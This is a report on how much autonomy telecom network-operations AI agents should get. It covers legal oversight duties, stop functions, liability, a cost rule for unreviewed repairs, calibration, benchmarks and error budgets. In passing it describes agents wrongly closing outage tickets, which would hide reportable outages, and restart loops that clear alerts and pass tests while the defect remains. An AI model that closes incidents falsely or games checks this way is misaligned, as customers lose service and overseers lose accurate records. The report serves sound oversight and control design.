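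The Commission adds that the system is high-risk only if a member state has identified the operator as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. Public telecom networks are among the services that can qualify. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, concludes that the same AI system falls outside the high-risk category when an operator without that status uses it.

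There are also good arguments for treating the agent as high-risk. The Commission's telecom examples are mostly tools that sort, advise or predict, and it is doubtful whether "trouble tickets management" covers an agent that changes routing. Its electricity examples suggest that it matters whether a system acts by itself. The Commission excludes a system that warns a grid control centre of outages, because the system does not act by itself and a false warning creates no outage. An agent in Tier 1 or Tier 2 does act by itself, and a wrong repair can create an outage. The Commission also treats a traffic control system as high-risk partly because its malfunction could obstruct ambulances. The same argument seems to apply to a network that carries the calls for those ambulances.

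Paragraph 1b makes this stronger because it refers to health and safety but not to physical integrity. Recital 55 also treats the health and safety of people as an alternative to the integrity of the infrastructure. The Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026, two months before the amendments took effect, and will have to reconcile its test with them. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not be binding either. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

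An agent that restarts silent cells and moves traffic between links is probably not high-risk, but one that can change emergency-call routing is much more likely to be. The Act classifies a system by its intended use, so one type of repair could make the whole agent high-risk, even if it also performs thousands of harmless restarts. The invented operator keeps emergency-call routing in Tier 4, which helps, but it should also remove that access from the agent's account and state the restriction in the agent's documentation. Leaving the decision to an engineer may not be enough to keep the agent out of the high-risk category, because the Commission lists anomaly detection for electricity grids as both high-risk and not high-risk, with only slightly different wording.

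AI built into a regulated product can also be classed as high-risk under separate rules that apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission mentions radio equipment as a possible case. The Omnibus excludes products from this classification if they need an outside assessment only because of risks that do not affect health or safety, such as radio interference.

### What Article 14 would require

The current text of Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, requires human oversight of a high-risk system in proportion to its risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

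The article does not require anyone to approve each action. Its only rule of that kind, a check by two people, applies to remote biometric identification. A high-risk agent could therefore work in Tier 1, although a regulator would probably ask why checking a sample afterwards is proportionate.

The stop function has to halt the system in a safe state. If an engineer presses stop when the agent has moved half of link A's traffic to link B, freezing the network at that point could leave some masts without a working route. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand whether the agent completes such a move or undoes it.

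The Act's *Recital 73* on oversight, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that a high-risk system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it cannot override. The account limits that enforce the tiers could serve as these constraints. An instruction in the agent's prompt would be a poor substitute because the agent can misread it.

Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents. According to the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), these include malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to health, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. An outage that ends the same day may not be irreversible, but it could still meet the definition if someone dies because an emergency call did not connect. The same outage may be reportable under several EU laws at once, and A&O Shearman notes that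 the AI Act has provisions to limit the overlap.

### Security duties in the EU and the UK

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, applies whether or not an agent is high-risk. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, notes that NIS2 replaced the security articles of the EU's telecom code in October 2024 and applies to even the smallest providers. The directive covers failures as well as attacks, so an outage that an agent causes by mistake can count as a significant incident. The operator must then send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

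NIS2 requires an operator's management to approve and oversee its security measures, and managers can be liable for failures. A list of repairs that software may make without review is arguably one of those measures, so management should approve it rather than leave the decision to the automation team alone. NIS2 does not require a person to approve individual repairs.

The Commission's 2024 implementing regulation under NIS2 is more specific, but it covers cloud, data-centre and managed-service providers, among others, and not telecom networks as such, so it matters to an operator that also sells those services. Such providers must document changes and, depending on the risk, test them and assess their possible impact beforehand. In an emergency they may depart from the usual procedure if they record the result and the reason.

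The UK comes closest to setting an autonomy tier by law. The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 protect "security critical functions", meaning those likely to have a material effect on the proper operation of the network or a material part of it. Before a significant or manual change to such a function, one authorised person must propose it and another must approve it. A 2022 code of practice explains how the government expects large and medium-sized operators to comply. The code is guidance, but Ofcom, the regulator, takes it into account and can require an operator to explain a departure from it.

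This rules out Tiers 1 and 2 for significant changes to these functions, and even Tier 3 may not be enough. An agent is not a person, so if it drafts a change, one engineer probably has to adopt the proposal and a second has to approve it. Routine automation is still possible, because a change that is neither significant nor manual does not need two people. Some changes are harder to classify. The invented operator restarts one of its ten core software instances 600 times a month and treats this as Tier 2. If it operated in the UK and those restarts counted as significant changes, each would need two people, and the agent would save much less time.

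### Outage reports and emergency calls in the US and Australia

Under the US FCC's long-standing thresholds, a mobile operator has to report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes, which is the number of users multiplied by the minutes they are without service. The operator has two hours from discovery to notify the FCC, three days to file an initial report and 30 days to file a final one. It has 30 minutes to warn emergency call centres about an outage that may affect them.

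In the earlier hypothetical case, a hung process took down 40 cells and cut off 30,000 customers. That outage reaches the reporting threshold of 900,000 user-minutes after 30 minutes. It therefore becomes reportable if an engineer takes 35 minutes to approve a restart that an agent could have completed in three. In this case, the law gives the operator a reason to allow the agent more autonomy.

It also makes an accurate closure time important. If an agent wrongly closes a ticket after 25 minutes, the record shows an outage too short to report, while customers remain without service. The operator should therefore calculate outage length from traffic counters, not from the ticket. The operator would also be prudent to assume that the reporting clock starts when the agent detects the outage, even if no employee has seen it.

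The main duty of American mobile operators in this area is to pass on every emergency call. The FCC's rules apply whether a person or an automated agent last changed the network.

Australia also regulates outcomes, but it adds a duty to follow up after an outage. The Emergency Call Service Determination 2019 requires operators to carry emergency calls and, after a significant network outage, to arrange welfare checks on people whose calls failed. Under a separate 2024 standard, they must also tell customers and the public about major outages. The rules have become stricter since the operator Optus failed to connect emergency calls.

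An agent could restart the equipment, confirm that traffic is back to normal and close the ticket before anyone has carried out a welfare check on a caller who failed to reach an ambulance. The agent should therefore search for failed emergency calls before closing a ticket, and pass the ticket to a person if it finds any.

### Turning the duties into tier rules

The middle column of the table below summarises the law. The tier rules in the right column are inferences, and a lawyer in the country concerned should check them.

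| Duty | Law: what it demands | Inference: tier rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (high-risk systems only, from 2 December 2027) | Human ability to oversee, override and stop | No tier is ruled out, but the agent needs a stop function with a defined safe state |
| NIS2 | Deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and a month; management approval of security measures | No tier is ruled out; management approves the tier policy, and the agent alerts a person to any large outage |
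| EU implementing regulation (cloud, data centres, managed services) | Record of changes; risk-based testing and assessment | Every repair needs an automatic impact check and a log entry |
| UK security regulations | Human decision by two people on significant or manual changes to security critical functions | Tier 3 or 4, with two engineers |
| US outage reporting | Deadlines from discovery | No tier is ruled out, but a person closes any incident near the reporting threshold |
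| US and Australian emergency-call rules | Result: the call connects; in Australia, also welfare checks | Tier 4 for emergency-call routing; no closure by the agent if emergency calls may have failed |

These rules work like an extra row in the hypothetical operator's table of factors, where the strictest row applies. If the operator's country has no rule about core router changes, those changes are still just as risky, and the other rows still apply.

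### Who is liable when the agent causes an outage

The operator remains answerable to its regulator because telecom security and outage rules place duties on the company that provides the network or service. A contract with a software vendor can require the vendor to help and to repay some of the cost, but it cannot transfer those duties.

Customers will usually also claim against the operator, because their contract is with the operator and not the vendor. The operator's obligations to them depend on that contract and on consumer law. However, a person physically injured by defective software can claim against its maker under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. No contract can exclude that claim. The directive does not cover a temporary loss of phone service in itself.

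Operators and vendors have more room to negotiate liability between themselves. In Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, Nokia and Ericsson both said that liability for an outage caused by an AI change depends on how the operator has deployed the agent, the commercial agreement, the authority the operator granted, the applicable law and the facts of the incident. This answer is cautious but probably correct.

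Liability for an outage can depend on why the capacity check did not prevent it. Suppose the invented operator's agent moves link A's traffic to link B at 20:00, overloads B and degrades service for 40,500 customers. If the vendor's software skipped the check, the vendor looks responsible. If the operator had switched the check off to speed up repairs, the operator is largely at fault. The check may also have run correctly on bad data. If the operator's inventory listed B at 12 Gbit/s when it can carry only 8, the move would have appeared to leave B at 80% load. The command and the outage are the same in all three cases, so investigators could tell which one occurred only from the logs.

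Even when it is clear who is at fault, the operator may recover little, because software contracts commonly cap what a vendor has to pay. Suppose the operator credits each of the 40,500 customers €4, or €162,000 in total, and the vendor's liability is capped at €100,000 (again, invented figures). The operator pays the remaining €62,000 even if the vendor accepts all the blame. A regulator's fine could be far larger, since Ofcom can fine an operator up to 10% of its relevant turnover for breaching its security duties. In some countries, a company may not be able to recover a fine from its supplier at all.

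Equipment makers want the operator to set the rules. Oguz Sunay of Nokia told Fierce Network that "the operator's policy must govern the outcome", with human judgement applied to governance and approval, not to every routine decision. Akhil Gokul of Ericsson said operators should control agents' permissions and keep authority over network changes. Arjun Nanjundappa of Samsung went further, arguing that operators should own the agent's whole loop of reasoning, action and observation. He would also restrict agents to limited actions, such as restarting one network function or changing one virtual slice of the network, and have them test actions on a simulated copy first.

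This is sound engineering advice, but it also suits the vendors, because a supplier is harder to blame when the operator keeps more authority. An operator that accepts the role should ask for what it needs to carry it out, above all a complete log of the agent's inputs, checks and commands that it can read without the vendor's help. Sunay himself warned that whoever controls the models, policies and context behind an agent's decisions could have more influence over the network than whoever hosts it. That party would also hold much of the evidence after an outage.

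Under the AI Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's legal duties. The original vendor must normally help with documentation and technical access, but the amended Article 25 exempts it if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. Vendors of NOC agents therefore have good reason to include such a clause in their contracts. An operator that later let such an agent repair emergency-call routing might then have to prove, without the vendor's help, that software it did not write complies with the Act. An operator that expects to need a high-risk system can require one when it buys, and the Commission's draft guidelines confirm that it can do so without disclosing whether the state has identified it as a critical entity.

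Responsibility is harder to trace when several agents are involved. One vendor's agent might diagnose the fault, another's might choose the repair, and the operator's own might run it. TeckNexus' *AI Agents Solved Telecom's Automation Problem* recommends deciding in writing, before an incident, who owns a decision made by such a chain, and reports that most of the industry cannot yet say who does. TM Forum has begun work on shared guardrails and a common policy language for agents that interact. Until such rules exist, the simplest arrangement is to make whoever grants the last agent its write access responsible for the whole repair. In a NOC, that is nearly always the operator.

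## Deciding when the agent acts alone

An operator is responsible for outages its agent causes, so it needs a way to decide within seconds whether a particular repair can go ahead without an engineer. The risk tiers and the law limit how much freedom an agent can have with each class of repair. Within those limits, some incidents should still not be left to the agent, because its diagnosis is unreliable or because the fault only resembles a familiar one.

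### Five checks in order

Software outside the agent checks each proposed repair in the following order. If the repair fails a check, the incident goes to an engineer.

1. The software looks for the action on a list of fixed exclusions, which the agent may never carry out alone.
2. It looks up the risk tier. Only Tiers 1 and 2 let the agent act without approval.
3. It checks whether the incident resembles earlier ones of its class.
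4. It compares the agent's stated confidence in the repair with the minimum for that class.
5. It compares the expected cost of acting now with the expected cost of waiting for a review.

The checks are ordered from most to least dependable. Looking up an action in a list needs no estimates, while the cost comparison needs six. A later check can't reverse an earlier one. For example, having only one engineer on shift at three in the morning raises the cost of waiting, but the agent still can't act alone on a repair that is on the exclusion list.

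Some exclusions, such as changes to emergency-call routing, come from the law, and others come from experience. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Large language models for optical network O&M* that engineers delete optical channels (wavelengths that share a fibre) at night and treat the task as high-risk because they could delete an unrelated channel by accident. Channel deletion would be a sensible exclusion, since the command for the wrong channel looks almost the same as the command for the right one.

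In *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) separate the part of a system that generates proposals from the part that executes them. Keeping the checks outside the agent follows this design. They argue that a system's degree of automation is a poor guide to whether it can be trusted to change a network, and that what it can infer has to match what it can verify and what it is authorised to do. For example, an agent may diagnose faults well long before anyone can verify its repairs.

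### Recognising a new kind of incident

Agents do much worse on unfamiliar faults. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can diagnose and repair faults in live cloud software. Each agent attempted all 90 problems three times. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.8% of runs on problems taken from older tests, but in only 28.2% on new kinds of failure. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, fell from 57.8% to 15.4%. Only 13 problems were of the new kind, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

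One of the faults was a disk with intermittent read errors. In every run, Claude Code and a specialised operations agent called Stratus blamed the application's error handling, and neither proposed examining the disk. An agent with such a plausible explanation is unlikely to report low confidence, so its confidence can't be used to check whether a fault is novel.

Specialising an agent can make this worse. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) compares agents at root cause analysis (RCA) on two collections of recorded failures, OpenRCA and RCAEval. It reports that an agent designed for OpenRCA found 5.1% of the causes in RCAEval, while a general-purpose coding agent found 38.0%.

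The simplest novelty check is the count of past cases in the tier table. A finer check uses numbers to record which alarms occurred, in what order, on which software version and at what traffic level, then measures the incident's distance from the nearest earlier incidents of the same class. The operator might set the limit so that 99% of past cases fall within it. At the invented operator, about 40 of the 4,000 stalled cells a month would then go to an engineer unnecessarily, which is a small amount of extra work.

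Checking whether the diagnosis explains all the evidence also helps. Clark and colleagues added unrelated minor faults to their test and found that agents always pursued the first plausible anomaly. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real cause and disregarded it. If a cell has stalled and the mast has also raised a power alarm, a diagnosis that explains only the stalled cell should fail the check.

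The counts have to start again when the equipment changes, because thousands of successful restarts on an old software version are poor evidence about the new one. If the invented operator upgraded every cell at once, the delay to autonomy would be short, since at 4,000 restarts a month engineers would see the first 100 within a day. But no novelty check can detect a new fault that produces the same alarms and counter readings as an old one.

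### Deriving the cost rule

An incident that passes the first four checks reaches the cost comparison, which has six inputs:

- p_a is the chance that the repair is wrong if the agent acts alone.
- p_h is the chance that it is wrong after an engineer has reviewed it.
- L is the cost of a wrong repair.
- c is the cost of the review, mostly the engineer's time.
- d is the cost of a minute's delay.
- t is the number of minutes the incident waits for the review.

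If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is p_a × L. If it waits, the expected cost is p_h × L for the errors that the engineer misses, plus c for the review and d × t for the delay. The agent should act alone when the first cost is lower:

p_a × L < p_h × L + c + d × t

Subtracting p_h × L from both sides gives the rule:

**(p_a − p_h) × L < c + d × t**

The left side is the expected loss that a review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. Engineers make errors when they review, so p_h is never zero. If they miss the same errors as the agent, p_h equals p_a and the left side is zero, however large L is.

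Under this rule, greater severity raises d, which favours acting at once, and greater action risk raises L, which favours a review. For the earlier router that still had a working uplink, d was close to zero, so the only drawback of a review would be the engineer's time.

The wait t should cover only the time an incident spends waiting for approval. Agents save time mostly by diagnosing faults faster, and an operator keeps that saving even if an engineer has to approve the repair. *From Automated to Autonomous* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested an agent on faults in a 5G core network. For an unreachable node, the agent cut the total repair time from 36 minutes to 5, compared with 17 for a rule-based script. Of the 31 minutes the agent saved, 27 came from analysis and only 4 from carrying out the repair. The paper doesn't report how often the agent's repair was wrong, so its results can't be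 used to estimate p_a.

### Two worked cases

All figures in this table are invented.

| | Restart a stalled cell | Change routing policy on a core router |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong repair, agent alone (p_a) | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of a wrong repair after review (p_h) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Cost of a wrong repair (L) | €400 | €2 million |
| Cost of the review (c) | €15 | €60 |
| Cost of a minute's delay (d) | €1 | €50 |
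| Wait (t) | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Loss that a review prevents | €6 | €30,000 |
| Price of the review | €35 | €1,060 |
| Result | Agent acts alone | Engineer reviews |

The agent's accuracy is the same in both cases, and so is the engineer's, so the results differ because of L. The router change is in Tier 3, so the second check would already have stopped it. Its calculation is a test of whether Tier 3 is the right tier.

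Neither result depends on precise estimates. The agent could restart the cell without a review unless a wrong restart cost more than €2,333, nearly six times the assumed figure. The router change would need a review unless a mistake cost less than about €71,000, and the estimate is €2 million, about 28 times as much. When a small error in one input would reverse the result, a review is the sensible default.

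The same figures help to choose between Tiers 1 and 2, which differ in whether an engineer reviews every repair before closure. An unreviewed cell restart has an expected loss of €8 (2% of €400), so a €15 review costs more than it saves, even if it undoes all the damage, and checking a sample of restarts is enough.

### Where the rule fails

The rule uses averages, which can omit the worst case. Suppose one cell restart in 100,000 sets off a regional outage that costs €50 million and that an engineer would have prevented. This adds €500 per restart to the left side, so the agent should never act alone. Yet at 4,000 restarts a month, the invented operator would expect such an outage only once in 25 months. It would have a nearly 40% chance of going two years without one, so its records can't show whether the risk exists.

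An operator can better guard against a regional outage by limiting what a repair can break. If the agent's account can restart only cells that carry no traffic, one at a time, such an outage becomes much harder to cause. Exclusions and tiers come before the cost comparison mainly because they limit the worst case without anyone having to estimate its probability.

The probabilities may also be unknown. For the agent to change the core router's policy alone, p_a would have to be below about 0.55%. After n repairs in a row without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is, by a standard approximation, 3/n. The operator would need about 540 router changes in a row without an error to show that p_a is that low. At 25 changes a month, that takes nearly 22 months, and the model behind the agent will have changed by then. Operators also rarely measure p_h, although the rule depends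 on it just as much.

The rule applies to each repair separately, but an agent can repeat the same error across many sites. Suppose a software update makes some idle cells look stalled. An engineer might restart three before becoming suspicious, but the agent may restart 300 in one night, each for the same reason. The loss will probably exceed 300 times €400, because phones normally switch to neighbouring cells and those are restarting too. All 300 restarts would pass the cost comparison, but a cap on repeated actions limits the damage.

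### Calibration and the confidence threshold

The 2% in the cell example is an average across restarts. In some, all the evidence points to a hung process, while in others the agent is close to guessing. The agent's stated confidence is useful if it is higher for the first group than for the second.

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its record. Of the repairs it proposes with 95% confidence, 95% should be correct. The operator can check this by grouping past proposals by stated confidence and counting the correct ones in each group. Even a perfectly calibrated agent can be unhelpful if it gives every repair 95% confidence, because the operator can't tell which repairs are riskier.

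The confidence number usually comes from the model itself. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a separate prompt that asks the model for a whole number from 0 to 100. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of when models decline to answer, gives a reason to distrust such numbers. It cites the argument that most tests grade answers only as right or wrong, which discourages models from abstaining because a guess scores at least as well as a blank. *I-CALM* tries to counter this by describing in the prompt what the model gains or loses by answering and by abstaining. An operator could describe its own gains and losses in the same way.

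The cost rule sets the threshold. For the cell restart, its two sides are equal when p_a is 9.25%, so a calibrated agent should act alone when its confidence is above about 91%. The next table applies different thresholds to the invented operator's 4,000 stalled cells a month. The cost column counts €400 for each wrong restart by the agent and €37 for each incident that goes to an engineer (€35 for the review and the wait, and €2 for errors the engineer misses).

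| Minimum confidence | Agent handles alone | Wrong restarts | Error rate | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,600 (40%) | 8 | 0.5% | €92,000 |
| 95% | 2,800 (70%) | 32 | 1.1% | €57,200 |
| 91% | 3,400 (85%) | 68 | 2.0% | €49,400 |
| 80% | 3,800 (95%) | 128 | 3.4% | €58,600 |
| None | 4,000 (100%) | 200 | 5.0% | €80,000 |

A higher threshold always lowers the error rate here, but it sends more incidents to engineers. Raising it from 91% to 99% saves €24,000 by preventing 60 wrong restarts, but adds 1,800 reviews, which cost €66,600. Lowering it from 91% to 80% lets the agent perform another 400 restarts, 60 of them wrong. Any error rate a vendor quotes is therefore incomplete without the share of incidents the agent handled.

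If the agent is overconfident, bad repairs can pass the threshold. Suppose it is right only 80% of the time when it states 95% confidence. Each of those restarts then has an expected loss of €80, more than twice the €37 cost of sending the incident to an engineer. If the agent still ranks its repairs correctly, the operator can fix this by replacing each stated confidence with the observed success rate and applying the threshold to that rate. This won't work if wrong repairs get the same confidence as right ones, because no threshold can separate them.

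The agent also has to state its confidence in the repair, which is different from its confidence in the diagnosis. In the tests by Clark and colleagues, agents that diagnosed a fault correctly went on to repair it in 68% to 89% of cases, depending on the agent and on whether unrelated faults were present. Agents that diagnosed the fault wrongly still repaired it in 22% to 62% of cases. Some recognised a symptom and applied a fix that happened to work, and others kept trying after their first attempt failed.

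### How accurate agents are

Most published tests use cloud software, where researchers can cause faults freely. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025), one of the best-known tests, from IBM, found that agents resolved only 11.4% of its scenarios in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.

Newer models do better on an easier version of the task. *ITBench-AA* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has 59 incidents in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. The model receives a snapshot of alerts, logs and connections and has to name the components that caused the incident, but it doesn't repair anything. In May 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. By November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

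OpenRCA also tests diagnosis, with 335 real failures. When the benchmark appeared, the best model solved about 11% of them, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). *From General Agents to RCA Experts* tested four recent models on OpenRCA and RCAEval and reports an average accuracy of 36.1%, with 51.2% for the best configuration, which used GPT-5.5. In one failed case from a telecom system, the agent correctly identified when a service delay occurred but named the error counter with the largest jump as the cause, when it was a downstream symptom. Better models may not fix such errors soon. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes a study that ran five models on OpenRCA and sorted their failures into twelve types. The main types persisted in the stronger models, and better prompts alone didn't remove them.

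Tests that include repairs give more mixed results. In *AOI* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57.0% overall on AIOpsLab, a set of 86 tasks in live cloud software. It succeeded in 10 of the 13 repair tasks (76.9%) but only 2 of the 13 root-cause tasks (15.4%). Across all 90 problems in SREGym, agents repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% and correctly diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6%.

Repairing a fault without a correct diagnosis may be acceptable for a hung process, but it is more worrying when the test accepts a fix that doesn't last. Clark and colleagues report that a program that just keeps restarting components can pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, because restarting clears the alert. The defect remains, so in a NOC this would be a false closure.

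### Telecom benchmarks

TeleLogs is the closest thing to a standard diagnosis test for mobile networks. In a question reproduced in *TeleResilienceBench* (2026), the model receives measurements from a test drive through a 5G network and must choose which of eight causes made the speed drop below 600 Mbit/s. *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks* (2025) introduced the test and reports over 95% accuracy for a model trained on such questions, and 93.23% after the researchers shuffled the labels and tables.

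Training makes a large difference on TeleLogs. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)* (2026), a specially trained model scored 94.2%, while the general model Qwen3-32B scored 12.6% without such training. Random guessing among the eight answers would score 12.5%. But TeleLogs is synthetic, and each question has one correct cause from a fixed list, whereas a real incident can have two causes or one that nobody has listed.

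Operators and researchers also compare models on a leaderboard run by GSMA, the mobile operators' association. In June 2026, *TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) claimed first place for its model, reporting an average of 89.6% over seven tests, 14.0 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16.3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, GSMA's Louis Powell reported in *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live* that AT&T's new model was in first place and that the top three models were all adapted to telecom.

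These averages mostly measure knowledge of standards, reading of tables and calculation. Only one of the seven tests, TeleLogs, is about diagnosing network faults, and none requires the model to write a configuration. GSMA tests that separately in TeleYAML, where a model turns an operator's intent into configuration. For an agent that repairs networks, TeleYAML scores matter more than the 89.6%, and all models scored low on it in the second edition of GSMA's benchmarks.

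The Indian IT company Tech Mahindra and the chip maker NVIDIA have tested a model on tasks closer to NOC work. They trained Qwen3-32B on synthetic incidents, with step-by-step procedures from telecom engineers and simulated tools for resetting equipment or checking alarms. NVIDIA reports that the accuracy of the model's incident summaries, which explain why the network was degraded or down, rose from roughly 20% to 60%. About four in ten summaries were still wrong on the vendor's own test.

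### From a benchmark score to p_a

Subtracting a benchmark score from 100% is the wrong way to estimate p_a. With a score of 56.2% on ITBench-AA, it would give a p_a of 43.8%, far above the 9.25% at which the cell restart stops being worth automating. The method has several flaws, some of which make the estimate too high and others too low.

On ITBench-AA, a model scores zero if it misses any true cause. If it finds them all, its score is the share of the components it named that are true causes. A score of 50% therefore does not necessarily mean that half the answers were correct. A model would also score 50% if it always found the single cause but always named one other component as well. In a NOC, whether that leads to a wrong repair depends on which of the two components the agent acts on.

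Benchmarks also contain a different mix of incidents. Their designers choose difficult problems, while 4,000 of the invented operator's incidents are stalled cells. An agent that fails on half of a benchmark could still be right about 98% of the stalled cells. It can also pass doubtful cases to an engineer, whereas most benchmarks count a missing answer as a failure.

Live work is also harder because unrelated faults can occur at the same time. Clark and colleagues found that every agent diagnosed fewer faults correctly when unrelated ones were present, with Claude Code's accuracy falling from 72.6% to 62.6%. A NOC with 20,000 incidents a month has about 28 new ones every hour. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) comes closer to these conditions, using a live system that runs continuously and develops overlapping faults.

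Repair scores can also hide harm done along the way. SREGym checks whether the system is healthy at the end. Stratus averaged 3.82 repair attempts when its diagnosis was wrong, compared with 1.88 when it was right. Failed attempts are tolerable in a test network, but in a telecom network each one could cut off customers. For p_a, an operator should count a repair as wrong if any step caused damage, even if the agent eventually fixed the fault.

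*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends reporting success rates together with the share of cases handled, the cases declined and the frequency of human intervention. It also recommends measuring rollback and collateral effects in repair tests. A benchmark that reported these figures would come much closer to giving p_a.

For now, benchmarks can help operators choose between models and find the kinds of fault each model handles badly. But an operator has to estimate p_a from its own incidents. It can have the agent propose repairs while engineers decide, then count how many proposals would have been wrong. A proposal that nobody carried out is harder to judge than a real repair, so the first estimate will be rough.

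### What researchers have tested with write access

The published evidence on agents that change live networks is thin. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* to assess whether safeguards keep pace with the authority given to agents. They searched 16 groups of sources up to 28 August 2026 and found 4,886 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant work, they read 585 texts in full and based their analysis on 185.

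Only 28 of the 185 test a language model on network or IT operations. Eight are benchmarks, four are general frameworks and three are safety evaluations. The other 13 are operational systems, meaning agents that researchers or companies have tried in an actual workflow.

| What the system may do | Systems | Where it was tried |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve and summarise information | 1 | Production |
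| Investigate with tools, without making changes | 7 | 5 in production, 1 in a controlled setting, 1 as an early live prototype |
| Propose changes or make limited ones | 5 | 1 in an operational case, 4 in controlled settings |
| Run the whole loop independently | 0 | |

Eight of the 13 systems therefore only read from the network, and most of these have run under production conditions. The other five have some power to make changes, and four of them have made limited ones, but most of the five have run only in the laboratory.

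None of the 13 evaluations covers the complete chain, in which an agent proposes a repair, an independent verifier checks it, the agent executes it, and the system rolls it back if it fails. No one has independently assessed any system's rollback. Testing the parts separately isn't enough, because one error can make several of them fail. If the inventory overstates link B's capacity, as in the earlier example, an agent and a verifier that both use the inventory will agree on a bad move.

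Bilal and colleagues call this pattern a capability-assurance gap. They propose a contract for each level of autonomy that specifies the permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks, execution limits, rollout and rollback duties, and audit records. They present it as their own synthesis, so nobody has yet shown that it makes agents safer.

The review lacked independent screening of each record by two people and a method registered in advance, and its thirteen very different systems are too few to support general percentages. More importantly, companies often don't publish what they run internally. An operator or vendor may have tested the full chain in private, and Malik's success rate for Microsoft's cloud network shows that companies do measure such things. But an operator that relies on independent published evidence has good grounds for letting an agent investigate faults, and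 much weaker grounds for choosing a value of p_a when the agent also makes the repair.

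## Setting the autonomy budget and changing it

An operator that can't yet estimate an agent's error rate well can still limit how much the agent does alone and count its errors. An autonomy budget is the operator's measured limit on how much an agent may do without review, and on how much of that work may be wrong, in a given class of repair over a given period. The cost rule decides one repair at a time, but the budget covers the whole class for a month or longer, so it can catch an agent that passes every separate check and is still wrong too often.

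### Three meanings of the term

Telecoms has no agreed definition of an autonomy budget, and writers in other fields mean different things by the term. The simplest meaning is a cap on what the agent may do or spend. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent hands over to a person when its chance of success is too low, when the action is irreversible, or when the cost exceeds an "autonomous spending limit". This limit does not depend on how well the agent's earlier actions went.

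A budget can also be an allowance of errors. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for governing company agents, allows an agent a limited number of wrong decisions and reduces its autonomy as it uses them up.

Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, uses "autonomy budget" for a joint limit on money, risk and human attention. The best plan has the highest expected value after subtracting its money cost, its expected failure loss and the attention it needs, each with its own weight. With everything converted to euros, this is close to the cost rule. But a NOC has good reason to keep attention separate, because an operator can't buy another hour of an engineer's time at three in the morning. Bhati writes about software development and presents the idea as a construct that still needs validation.

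The autonomy budget here combines a cap on the agent's actions with an allowance for errors. Reviewers' capacity separately limits how many repairs the agent can hand over.

### The error budget

The allowance of errors comes from site reliability engineering. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, developers want to release software quickly and reliability engineers want fewer changes, so the balance between them used to depend partly on who negotiated better. An error budget replaces this negotiation with a number. Both sides agree in advance on a service level objective (SLO), the target share of requests that succeed, and the budget is the share that may fail. Under Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018), a service with a 99.9% target that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them.

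Google treats the target as a maximum as well as a minimum, since a service that never uses its budget is probably changing too slowly. Similarly, if an agent makes two errors a month against an allowance of 20, the operator could lower the confidence threshold so that the agent handles more incidents.

Telukunta and colleagues apply the formula to an agent's decisions:

**B = (1 − SLO) × N**

B is the number of wrong decisions allowed, SLO is the target share of correct decisions, and N is the number of decisions the agent makes alone. If the agent alone makes all of the invented operator's 4,000 cell restarts a month and the target is 99.5%, B is 0.005 × 4,000, or 20 wrong restarts. If a strict confidence threshold left the agent with 1,600 restarts, B would be 8.

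This target is stricter than the cost rule requires. In the earlier calculation, reviewing every restart cost more than it saved, even though the agent was wrong 2% of the time. The operator chooses 99.5% because 0.5% of restarts go wrong even after an engineer reviews them, and it wants an agent working alone to do no worse. The examples below assume a newer agent that normally meets this target and handles all 4,000 restarts.

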